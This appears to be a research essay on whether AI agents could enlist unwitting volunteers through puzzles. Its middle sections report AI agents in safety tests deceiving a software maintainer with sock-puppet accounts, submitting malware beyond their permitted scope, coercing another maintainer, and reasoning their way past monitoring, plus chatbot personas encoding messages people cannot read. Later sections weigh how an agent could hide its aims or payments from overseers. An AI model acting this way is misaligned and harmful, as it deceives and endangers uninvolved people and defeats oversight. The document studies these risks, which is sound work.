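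All nine players at least mostly agreed that the game kept to its theme, and eight found the story coherent, so the storyline drift seen in 2023 was largely under control. But six thought their choices made little or no difference, and seven found few surprises. Five thought the game master often misunderstood what they were trying to do, and eight saw it behave strangely.

Berlaimont and colleagues blame some of this on the short memory they gave the storyteller. They also used fairly small, old models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so a current model with a longer memory would probably understand players better. But they see a conflict between keeping a story coherent and letting players change it, which a better memory may not remove. The makers of *The Beast* could rewrite their story to suit the players, but an agent with a particular job to get done would have less freedom to do that.

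Players can also divert an AI organizer from its task, and they may find this more fun than working for it. Six of the nine said it was fairly or very easy to get around the game master's checks. In 2025, some viewers of the AI Village had gotten the agents to look at cat pictures.

Puzzles have to be solvable, and language models can help with that. *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025) tested models on puzzles from school linguistics competitions, in which the solver usually gets a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with their translations and has to work out the rules. OpenAI's o1 beat the average student on most kinds of puzzle. On the easiest puzzles about sentence structure, it scored 98% and the students 46%. On the hardest puzzles about writing systems, however, it scored about 25% and the students 45%.

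Majmudar and Filatova also asked models to write new puzzles. The quality of a puzzle is hard to judge because there are no formal criteria and few linguists have experience designing puzzles, so the researchers asked past participants in the competitions to help them work out how to evaluate the results.

An AI can check that its own puzzle has an answer by solving it, but this doesn't show how hard the puzzle will be for people. o1 did best on well-known languages such as Italian and Japanese, probably because its training had already covered them and it didn't need the clues. Newer models have more knowledge and solve more puzzles, so how easily they solve one may be an even worse guide to its difficulty for people.

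Hon's solution for *Perplex City* was to start with puzzles that were too hard and release hints as needed. An AI agent would be well suited to this because it could read every post at any hour and offer a hint whenever people got stuck. Doing the same would have exhausted the small team behind *The Beast*. But the agent could only do this if people stayed long enough to post their wrong answers.

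## Have AI systems drawn people into work by deception or mystery?

In July 2026, an AI agent invented several people to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. It was trying to pass a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced AI models can do.

### A student reads the code

UK AISI tests AI agents' hacking skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single long effort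 by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent had wrongly concluded that it could get into the range through myNetwork, a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and suggest changes, but a maintainer decides which ones to accept. The agent suggested a change containing malware and urged the maintainer to approve it.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on Reuters reporting, the agent responded by altering the code and saying the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing. It then used a second account, a sock puppet, to pose as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the change and thought it would be helpful.

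Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI. He began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts disagreed with him. He settled the matter by running the code on an isolated system and asking Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to help evaluate it. The code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

The MIT balloon team had faced the same difficulty, since several matching reports may all come from one source. Demir was lucky to have a better test than counting opinions. Members of a history forum who wondered about the sundial agent's riddle would have no such test to run, and a second account vouching for the first might be enough to reassure them.

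The agent needed one particular person's approval, so a real crowd was of no use to it, but a fake one could put pressure on him. It also wrote to developers directly, and some of its messages contained harmful files. If the maintainer had agreed, he would have been a fully unwitting participant, because both the organizer and the purpose were hidden.

In the same set of runs, one agent did make something closer to an open call for help, but it was addressing other AIs. It left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with any other agents attempting the challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used those accounts.

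### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several that were off limits, but didn't include rules for using the internet. AISI had thought it unnecessary to tell a modern model not to deceive strangers.

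In some runs, AISI also mistakenly gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, which led them to think no permitted solution existed. This may have pushed them toward more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some runs misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they would be elsewhere. It has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

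In August, AISI saw no clear sign of similar behavior outside tests, though there had been one somewhat similar case. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind the Manchester meetup, suggested a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was coercion, and the maintainer knew exactly what the agent was trying to do, but it had the same aim of getting a volunteer project to accept code.

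### Real people as "personas"

While trying to deceive the myNetwork maintainer, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters AISI had written into the test. If it sincerely believed that, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than a willingness to manipulate people.

Anthropic said little at first, stating that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23. By then it was calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

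AISI published its own follow-up on the same day. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent. When a long task fills up a model's working memory, the software replaces the history with a summary, and the model carries on from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and edited it in up to 16 places. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they did two things with each edited summary:

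- They let the model continue its task, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of its actions.
- Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was continuing the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

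Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all Anthropic's.

Mythos 5 could work out that the maintainer was real, but it tended not to do so when the answer would have got in its way. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

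The Go Game players made a similar mistake when they took a hotel employee for a planted actor and so ignored his refusal. They wanted the game to continue, much as Mythos 5 seems to have been biased toward finishing its task. Such an agent may also ignore a person who says "I'm real, please stop."

This explanation is uncertain because it relies heavily on the models' own written reasoning and their answers to questions, which may not show what drives their behavior. AISI also lacks detailed knowledge of how the companies trained the models. But Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. The model's bad arguments made its actions look justified, which would probably have kept the company's monitoring system from flagging them.

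### Twenty-nine percent in a simulation

The incident involved one strange transcript and a few milder ones, so AISI built a larger test to see how common the behavior was. It ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, looked for attacks that reach a target by tampering with software it depends on. They had a model write 100 scenarios, each of which puts the agent partway through a difficult hacking challenge, with a summary of everything that has already failed and a list of permitted targets. The agent also has internet access. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulates the output of every command and the replies of every developer. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

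GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to open an account, so the rates might have been higher with longer runs.

GPT-6 Astra created false identities, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sometimes made itself look trustworthy by making harmless contributions to a project before the malicious one. Russian handlers in Ukraine similarly made harmless requests first, but they did so to prepare recruits for worse jobs.

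In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, it also asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. Each time, it received the same automated reply telling it to proceed using its best judgment. It treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for approval.

When the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks in those ten scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

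In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results from the same test for eight models. They also looked at the main reasons the models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
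| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a model that stops because it can't open an account may continue once it can.

All of these numbers are hard to interpret because the models may have realized that they were in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may therefore have done things that it wouldn't do on the real internet. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of its behavior, and perhaps some of the increase over earlier models.

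They are still worried, for several reasons. GPT-6 Astra often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets after saying they were probably real. Some of its evidence was also wrong. In one case, it declared a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. The attacks also broke the rules of the challenge, whether or not the targets were real.

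The newer Anthropic models raise the opposite problem, because they suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the low figures for its successors mean that they are better behaved or better at noticing tests.

In a separate set of scenarios, GPT-6 Astra also contacted simulated people to ask for help. This was the closest these tests came to recruitment, but the model was still asking individuals for help rather than offering a group something it might enjoy. In both the incident and the simulations, the agents relied on reassurance, false credentials and persistence. They used an open-source project's ordinary routine, in which strangers offer code and someone reviews it, and did not need to make it more enjoyable.

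### Seeds and spores

Mystery played a much larger part in what happened to chatbot users in 2025. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post from a Reddit forum about AI in which a user describes unsettling conversations with ChatGPT, which had started calling itself Nexis. The post then switches to the chatbot's voice: "This post wasn't written by this user. I, Nexis, wrote it."

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Around the start of April 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o began reporting that their AI had "awakened". The personas that emerged had names and personalities and were strikingly fond of spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas. Users who had shown little interest in AI filled their accounts with manifestos their chatbot had written.

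According to Lopez, the persona would then usually start a project, and the user would carry it out. The projects took several forms:

- **Seeds** are short prompts that are meant to bring out a similar persona when somebody else pastes them into a chatbot.
- **Spores** are files that describe one particular persona in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another company's model.
- Users set up forums, chat servers and websites where they could share seeds and spores and let their personas talk to one another.
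- Some users published long treatises, often with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models.
- Others campaigned for AI rights. Lopez finds this the least troubling kind of project, because it was mostly honest.

In some posts, personas wrote in emojis and alchemical symbols, and often said the aim was to let AIs communicate in a way that people couldn't read. In one exchange, two personas switched to a standard computer encoding for the rest of their conversation. The users copied and pasted these messages back and forth. By the summer, some users were posting almost nothing they had written themselves.

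Lopez tried a few of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later model, and they produced the right kind of persona about half the time. Lopez also asked several models to translate a message made of symbols. Most gave loosely similar readings, about freeing the mind and building connections, but one found no meaning. Such messages could therefore carry a mood or a theme, but probably not instructions precise enough to organize anything.

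This case superficially resembles the scenario in question, because AIs produced mysterious texts and people did unpaid work to spread them. But the users mostly passed the codes along rather than trying to solve them, and the personas were openly AIs, which was their whole appeal. Only the purpose might have been hidden, and it isn't clear that there was one.

### Whose idea was it?

Lopez attributes interests to the persona and compares it to a parasite. The persona doesn't need a plan for the comparison to hold, because parasites can exploit their hosts without intending to. Lopez admits to having no good idea what many of the manifestos were for, but suspects they were mostly self-expression by the AI.

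A chain letter has no intentions, but whichever wording persuades the most people to copy it and pass it on becomes the most common. Seeds could spread the same way. If thousands of people try odd prompts and share the ones that produce a striking reply, those prompts will spread whether or not any model is trying to spread them.

The users could also have been leading the chatbots. Chatbots tend to go along with the people they talk to, and an interest in mysticism was one of the strongest predictors of who was affected, along with heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics and a history of mental illness. Lopez found a few personas that opposed the spiral activity, and thought they were mirroring their users. The enthusiastic personas may have been doing the same. But most of the users had never shown any sign of wanting to start such a project, and people with apparently nothing else in common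 ended up with the same spirals and symbols. That suggests that at least the themes came from the model.

A reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected on different grounds: the account describes what people did but includes little about what they believed. If they thought their chatbot was a conscious being in danger, they may have seen their posts as humanitarian aid, which the reader considered "misguided altruism" rather than parasitism. In that case they were willing volunteers with a cause, like the QAnon followers who thought they were saving children, and curiosity was only part of what kept them going. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, takes the parasite comparison more seriously and considers what it would predict, which is a sensible way to test whether the comparison is more than a vivid description.

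Lopez's evidence is also limited because it comes mainly from public posts, with only a few full conversations, so it is often impossible to tell who suggested what. People who closed the window after their chatbots became mystical don't show up on Reddit. Lopez also stresses that delusions were the exception, many cases seemed fairly harmless, and the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

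The users' work produced modest results. They spread a lot of text, but forums meant for people soon removed most of it, which is partly why users set up their own forums. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilization, but Lopez found these silly, with little serious effort to be realistic. Every project on the list could be done at a computer, so the list is weak evidence about whether a chatbot's admirers would go out and photograph a sundial.

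### No puzzle so far

The cases differ in who wanted the work done and in what the people involved could have known.

| Case | Who had the goal? | What was hidden? | Who was involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI incident | AISI set the challenge, but the agent decided to target real people | The AI behind the accounts and the purpose of the code | Individual developers and a student who intervened |
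| GPT-6 Astra simulations | AISI set the challenge, but the agent decided to target outsiders | The same, when the agent used false identities | Simulated developers |
| Matplotlib dispute | The agent wanted its code accepted | The demand itself was open | One maintainer |
| Spiral Personas | Unclear; perhaps the chatbot, the user or neither | The meaning of some messages, but not the AI | Individuals, who then formed communities |

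None of these cases shows an AI using a puzzle to get a community to do work the AI needed. The AISI agent had a definite need and hid both itself and its purpose, but it targeted individuals and offered them nothing to enjoy. The Spiral Personas had a community and plenty of mystery, but no identifiable job. The AI Village agents came closest when they planned a worldwide scavenger hunt, but they never managed to run it and had no reason to disguise it.

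A successful case might be hard to spot, since people who enjoyed a riddle would have little reason to investigate it. AISI found out about its agent because of unusual network traffic, and Demir found the malware because he could read the code, but a photograph of a sundial would have provided neither clue.

Another, simpler reason an agent might not have tried is that it had quicker options than designing a game and waiting for people to play it. In AISI's test, the agents opened more accounts to get supporters, and one looked for collaborators by leaving a note for other agents.

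## When would volunteers serve an AI better than paid workers or its own effort?

An agent that needs something done can do the work itself, pay someone, or find volunteers. The first option is usually the quickest, and AI can now do most of what puzzle communities are famous for.

### What is left for people

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 riddles, ciphers and logic problems that hobbyists had set for one another on the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% of them, and 91% were solved by at least one of the nine. Ciphers were among the hardest categories, probably partly because the models couldn't use tools. An agent can normally write a program to try thousands of keys. Models have only recently become good at such puzzles. When *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared 51 models on 20 kinds of logic puzzle, those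 released before late 2024 solved almost none.

*The Beast* needed a crowd partly because hardly anyone knew biology, Morse code and Kannada. A current model can handle all three, so an agent has little reason to ask for help decoding a message.

People can still do things that an agent can't do through a browser. They can visit a churchyard to see whether the sundial is there, or carry a parcel. They have a legal identity, which Schiavo needed to sign the rental agreement for the AI Village's San Francisco showcase. They know things about their streets that nobody has written down, and a caretaker who ignored a stranger's email may unlock a gate for a neighbor.

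Volunteers are much better suited to jobs that many people would do for fun, such as photographing a sundial, than to jobs that very few would enjoy, such as signing a lease.

### Players have chatbots too

People who like puzzles will work hard without pay. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported over 5,000 participants in about 280 teams at that year's MIT Mystery Hunt. The winners spent around 50 hours on about 230 puzzles and received a themed coin.

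But these people can use AI as well, which is a problem for an organizer who wants them to leave the house. Suppose somebody has scanned an old book that lists the mottoes on the city's sundials. A player could get the answer to the sundial agent's riddle from a chatbot in a minute and post it on the forum, and the agent would get no photographs.

The riddle works only if part of the answer exists nowhere except on the stones. In a similar test, Sharma and colleagues withheld the pictures from 100 illustrated puzzles, and the scores of the two best models fell by 24 and 35 points. A player's chatbot also lacks information it needs until somebody visits the dial and takes the photograph the agent wants.

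Releasing hints when players get stuck, as Hon did with *Perplex City*, makes this harder to manage, because hints help models too. On puzzles whose setters had supplied hints, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55% with the hints and 45% without them, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50% with them and 35% without. These figures rest on only about 40 puzzles, but the effect is unsurprising. A hint meant to send people outside could instead let a chatbot solve the puzzle without anyone going out.

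AI may also discourage beginners. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 hacking contest, while most of the teams that could have used the help didn't use them. If the same happens in a puzzle community, a few experts with agents could solve the easy clues before anyone else has read them. A core group already solved clues first in *The Beast*, but the others could at least enjoy following along and contributing an unusual skill. A skill such as knowing Kannada is worth less to the group when everyone has a chatbot that knows it too.

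Errands don't have this problem, because anyone nearby can do them. But the people who most enjoy puzzles may not enjoy errands. The 2026 Mystery Hunt also gave teams credit for small scavenger-hunt tasks, and one team that finished the hunt soon ignored all but the quickest tasks because it couldn't justify sending anyone away from the puzzles. An agent that needs 14 photographs might do better to recruit walkers or local historians than expert solvers.

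### Renting a human

The obvious alternative to recruiting volunteers is to pay people. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs the agents can't do themselves. Workers list their location, skills and rates. A person or an agent can post a task, describing the work and the proof of completion required. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the work.

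In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) measured what such customers ask for by collecting all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on February 20. Customers had posted 99 of them through programmatic channels, meaning software connections rather than the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

A programmatic post doesn't prove that an AI decided to hire someone, because people can use these channels too. But one account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which would be hard to do by hand. The count could also be too low, since an agent using a browser looks like any other visitor.

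Some of the tasks were very close to what the sundial agent needs. One offered $10 for GPS-tagged photographs of a glacier. Another was to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. The task in a group of posts was to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where software would collect it. Mehta and Deshkumar also found plenty of fraud, such as bulk orders for new email accounts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, warns against generalizing from this one early sample of one site.

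Workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for an AI. The site labeled the customer "human" on 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 programmatic ones. An agent can therefore pay people without revealing that it is an AI. A worker on this site could have known as little about the organizer as a player in a mysterious online game.

The site attracted far more workers than it employed. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers, because a single post can ask hundreds of people to follow a social media account, but customers had filled only about 1% or 2% of them. The median task drew 29 applications. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

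By its own count, RentAHuman has since grown. It reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of its launch, and its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The number of jobs is far smaller. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 tasks in a search on May 31, and customers had already cancelled 404 of them. Two rival sites were nearly empty. In October, *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) reported complaints from workers who had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

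Humans also seem to do most of the hiring. Of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks, 676 carried a "human" label and 72 named an agent or bot. About 75% of the agents' tasks involved physical action, compared with 45% of the humans' tasks. This would fit with agents hiring people mainly for physical work, but the 72 tasks came from only 20 account names, and nobody could verify the labels. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, agrees that people post most of the listings. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." An artist named Peter Weiler had actually hired the worker to see how the site operated.

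Pérez Colomé also found a stranger job in Porto, Portugal, that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it anyway. To get volunteers to do the same, an organizer would have to invent a reason why the walk mattered, and then deal with their speculation about it.

### Two hundred noticeboards

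Suppose a user asks an agent for up-to-date photographs of 200 public noticeboards, to find out which ones people still use. The agent can look for existing pictures online and email the local councils, but somebody will have to visit most of the boards.

At $25 each, 200 photographs would cost $5,000. They might cost only $2,000, since the median pay for the location checks and similar tasks in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $10.

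If 1% of the people the agent reaches volunteer, each volunteer takes one photograph, and half of the photographs are usable, the agent has to reach 200 people for each usable photograph. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

If the AI assigns each volunteer a particular board, it must reach about 40,000 people to get the 200 usable photographs it needs, assuming it keeps recruiting for each board until it has a good picture. If it approached only 200 people about each board, about 73 boards would by chance be left without one.

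The total is much higher if volunteers choose boards at random, because they will photograph some boards again and again. The first usable photograph always shows a new board. Once the agent has 100 boards, only half of the usable photographs show a new one. When a single board is missing, the chance is one in 200, so that board takes 200 more usable photographs on average. Covering all 200 boards therefore takes

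200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200) ≈ 1,176

usable photographs, and the agent must reach about 235,000 people. The last board alone takes as many photographs as the whole job would have taken with assigned locations.

| Share of people who take part | Share of photographs that are usable | People to reach, assigned boards | People to reach, random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4,000 | 24,000 |
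| 1% | 90% | 22,000 | 131,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 40,000 | 235,000 |
| 0.4% | 50% | 100,000 | 588,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 400,000 | 2,351,000 |

About 0.4% of the *I Love Bees* audience went to a payphone, and those players had a story and a deadline to motivate them. A local history forum might get 10% of its members to take part if the boards were near their homes, but the agent would still need to reach 4,000 people. Real volunteers would also photograph boards in busy places repeatedly and skip remote ones instead of choosing at random, so the figures in the last column are probably too low.

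A few enthusiasts would help more than a bigger audience. If each participant photographed five assigned boards instead of one, the agent would need to reach only 8,000 people instead of 40,000. This is plausible because 33 players supplied about an eighth of the ESP Game's labels, though cycling around a county takes more effort than typing a label.

The duplicates also have some value. With 1,176 usable photographs, the agent would have an average of nearly six per board, so it could compare them and notice a fake or a wrong location. That check works only if people took their pictures independently of one another.

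A mixture of volunteers and paid workers looks best. Volunteers choosing boards at random would cover the first 180 with about 456 usable photographs, which means reaching 91,000 people. The agent could then pay $500 for the last 20. Getting those from volunteers too would mean reaching another 144,000 people.

Even with assigned boards, volunteers cost less than $5,000 only if the agent can reach each person for less than 12.5 cents. If boards are chosen at random, the limit is about 2 cents. Posting on a forum is free, but only a large forum has 40,000 readers, and most of them won't live near a missing noticeboard.

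### Comparing the three options

| | Volunteers | Paid workers | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | No wages, but the agent needs an audience and an enjoyable task | A median of $25 per worker on RentAHuman in February 2026 | Computing costs |
| **Speed** | Nine hours for DARPA's balloons, 17 years for a mystery song | Possibly the same day if a suitable worker lives nearby | Often minutes or hours for digital work |
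| **Reliability** | People drop out, guess or repeat one another | Workers must send proof before they are paid, but can fake it | Good on many digital tasks |
| **Control** | Players decide what the task means | The agent can specify a time, place and method | The agent chooses each step |
| **Secrecy** | No payments, but players discuss the task with one another | Fewer questions, but the site and the payment leave records | No helpers to talk, though the developer may keep logs |
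| **Scale** | Thousands if the task catches on | As many as the budget allows | Many copies, none of them in a churchyard |

Much of an organizer's control over workers comes from paying them. Nearly a third of the tasks YeckehZaare examined required workers to prove who they were, and more than a third required a photograph. About a fifth called for work, availability or evidence on several occasions. Paid workers accept these demands because they want the money. Most players would soon quit a game that required identity documents before they could look at a sundial.

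Faked proof is a bigger concern with paid workers than with volunteers. Someone who wants $25 could generate a picture of a noticeboard instead of taking a bus to see it, whereas a volunteer who doesn't feel like going can stay at home. The survey of agent research mentioned above says that hiring sites must find ways to authenticate workers' evidence without subjecting them to invasive surveillance. An agent that pays people would have to solve the same problem.

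Money can also be hard for an agent to get. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that the news site *Futurism* received over six weeks from AI agents asking for money, all from a network called iLands. One agent, "Yun", wanted to earn its first $20 and had received no orders in 26 days, so it couldn't have hired anybody. But an agent that can't find one customer is also unlikely to attract a large community of volunteers.

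The agents that can attract volunteers may therefore not be the ones that need them. An established account with many followers could probably earn or raise $5,000. A new account with no money usually has no audience either, unless it finds a community that already cares about the subject, as the sundial agent did.

### What this means for catastrophic risk

The best argument for worrying about volunteers starts with the lack of a payment trail. An agent pursuing a goal its developer never intended could post a riddle on a forum without creating a bill for anyone to question, but to hire workers it might have to spend money that someone else controls. Parolari points out that RentAHuman's own instructions allow for a person to supervise and approve payments, so an unexplained charge could expose the plan. The Decoder reported that RentAHuman's first workers were to receive stablecoins, which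 are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Paying this way doesn't entirely hide the payment, because transfers usually leave a public record even when no names are attached.

The case for volunteers is stronger when a plan needs many people. It might need information from hundreds of places at about the same time, and hundreds of small payments from one account would look odd. MIT's team found DARPA's balloons with the help of thousands of people, most of whom received nothing.

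Volunteers may also have access that an agent can't buy. Someone who would be suspicious of $25 from a stranger might happily answer a question about their town or job because a community they like is stuck on it. The agent doesn't need to know who that person is, because members can pass the question to the right people, as they did in the Tag Challenge.

However, crowds are slow, and a dangerous plan usually gets riskier the longer it takes. They also work in public. Players of *The Beast*, who were only curious about a film, traced the game to Microsoft. The patience and dislike of loose ends that make someone good at an open-ended mystery also make them likely to ask who is behind it, whereas a worker paid €9 to walk in circles can forget about the task afterward.

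Crowds are also hard to steer, as the organizers of the Go Game found. Volunteers who improvise would serve an agent poorly if it needed one delicate step done correctly.

Few steps in the usual catastrophe scenarios need a large crowd, which weakens the argument that volunteers are useful for their numbers. Yudkowsky's scenario needs only one helper. An AI with a few hundred dollars would be better off hiring that person than running a game, and an AI that could design the rest of the plan could probably get the money. The payment trail would matter only if someone was watching the account closely enough to act before the job was finished.

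Volunteers seem to have an advantage only in a fairly narrow set of cases. The agent must be unable to spend money unnoticed but able to reach a large audience. Many people must be able to do the job separately and talk about it openly without giving the plan away, and some mistakes must be acceptable. Photographing noticeboards is such a job. Collecting harmless-looking information early in a dangerous plan could be another, but most of the later steps probably wouldn't be.

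An agent could also split the work, as it did with the last 20 noticeboards, giving volunteers the large, harmless part and one or two paid workers the part that required precise instructions. The volunteers would have no payments to explain and would find nothing suspicious in their own task, and the paid workers might never hear about the game. Vinge's Rabbit divides its work in much the same way.

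## Would anyone notice?

An organizer who works through volunteers may hide both who set the task and what it is for, and people can discover one without the other. Players of *The Beast* traced the game to Microsoft and still had to guess what Microsoft wanted. *Pokémon Go* players always knew which company had their scans, but many learned about its military partnership from a newspaper.

| | Could they discover the organizer? | Could they discover the purpose? |
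|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | They can question the organizer and look up its websites and accounts | They know their own task, and other people's if they compare notes |
| **Moderators** | They know how old an account is and what it has posted on their forum | They can read every public post but don't know what happens to the results |
| **Platforms** | They hold login records and can link accounts across forums | They might notice similar requests in unrelated places |
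| **The AI's developer** | It can match posts to its own logs | The agent's instructions and written reasoning may state the goal |
| **People affected by the result** | They may have no contact with the organizer at all | They may notice the effects, perhaps too late |

The developer can see the agent's purpose most clearly, but only if the agent runs on the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, in which case no AI company has the logs. The people affected have the most reason to investigate, as Ukraine's security service did in Kharkiv, but they may have no evidence until something happens to them.

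### Looking behind the curtain

Puzzle communities are unusually good at finding organizers. One player of *The Beast* simply looked up its websites in a public register.

Online audiences have also exposed creators who denied that their work was fiction. In 2006 a YouTube channel called lonelygirl15 appeared to be the video diary of Bree, a home-schooled 16-year-old. Suspicious viewers found that someone had applied to trademark the channel's name. Three fans then used an online trap to trace messages from Bree's account to the offices of a Hollywood talent agency. About three months after the first videos, the creators admitted that Bree was a character played by an actress. Many viewers kept watching, and the series ran until 2008.

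ARG players also learned to be careful about new mysteries. Unfiction, for years their main forum, had an area for rumors, where players tried to work out whether a strange website was a game, an advertisement or somebody's real problem. Cicada 3301 attracted so many imitators that solvers accepted only messages with its cryptographic signature. This kept out the fakes, but it proved only that each message came from whoever held the same secret key, so solvers could confirm that a puzzle was genuine and still know nothing about the person who set it.

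An AI agent might leave fewer clues than the people behind lonelygirl15, who had a trademark application and an agency. The sundial agent has one forum account and no website, so the players would have to judge it mostly by how it writes and behaves.

AI models can now often identify who wrote a text from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed models a single text and asked who wrote it, without giving them web access or a list of suspects. Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When the text came from a model made by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company 98% of the time. A forum member with doubts about a riddle could paste it into a chatbot and get an opinion on who or what wrote it for a few cents.

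Analyzing writing style works better against a human organizer than against an AI. It might reveal the name of a person who has posted for years, though Opus 5.5 identified none of the Reddit accounts that were new to the forum in question. An AI organizer's style can reveal at most which company trained the model. Millions of people use the same models, so the forum would still not know who had started the agent, or whether that person knew what it was doing.

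### Fourteen websites

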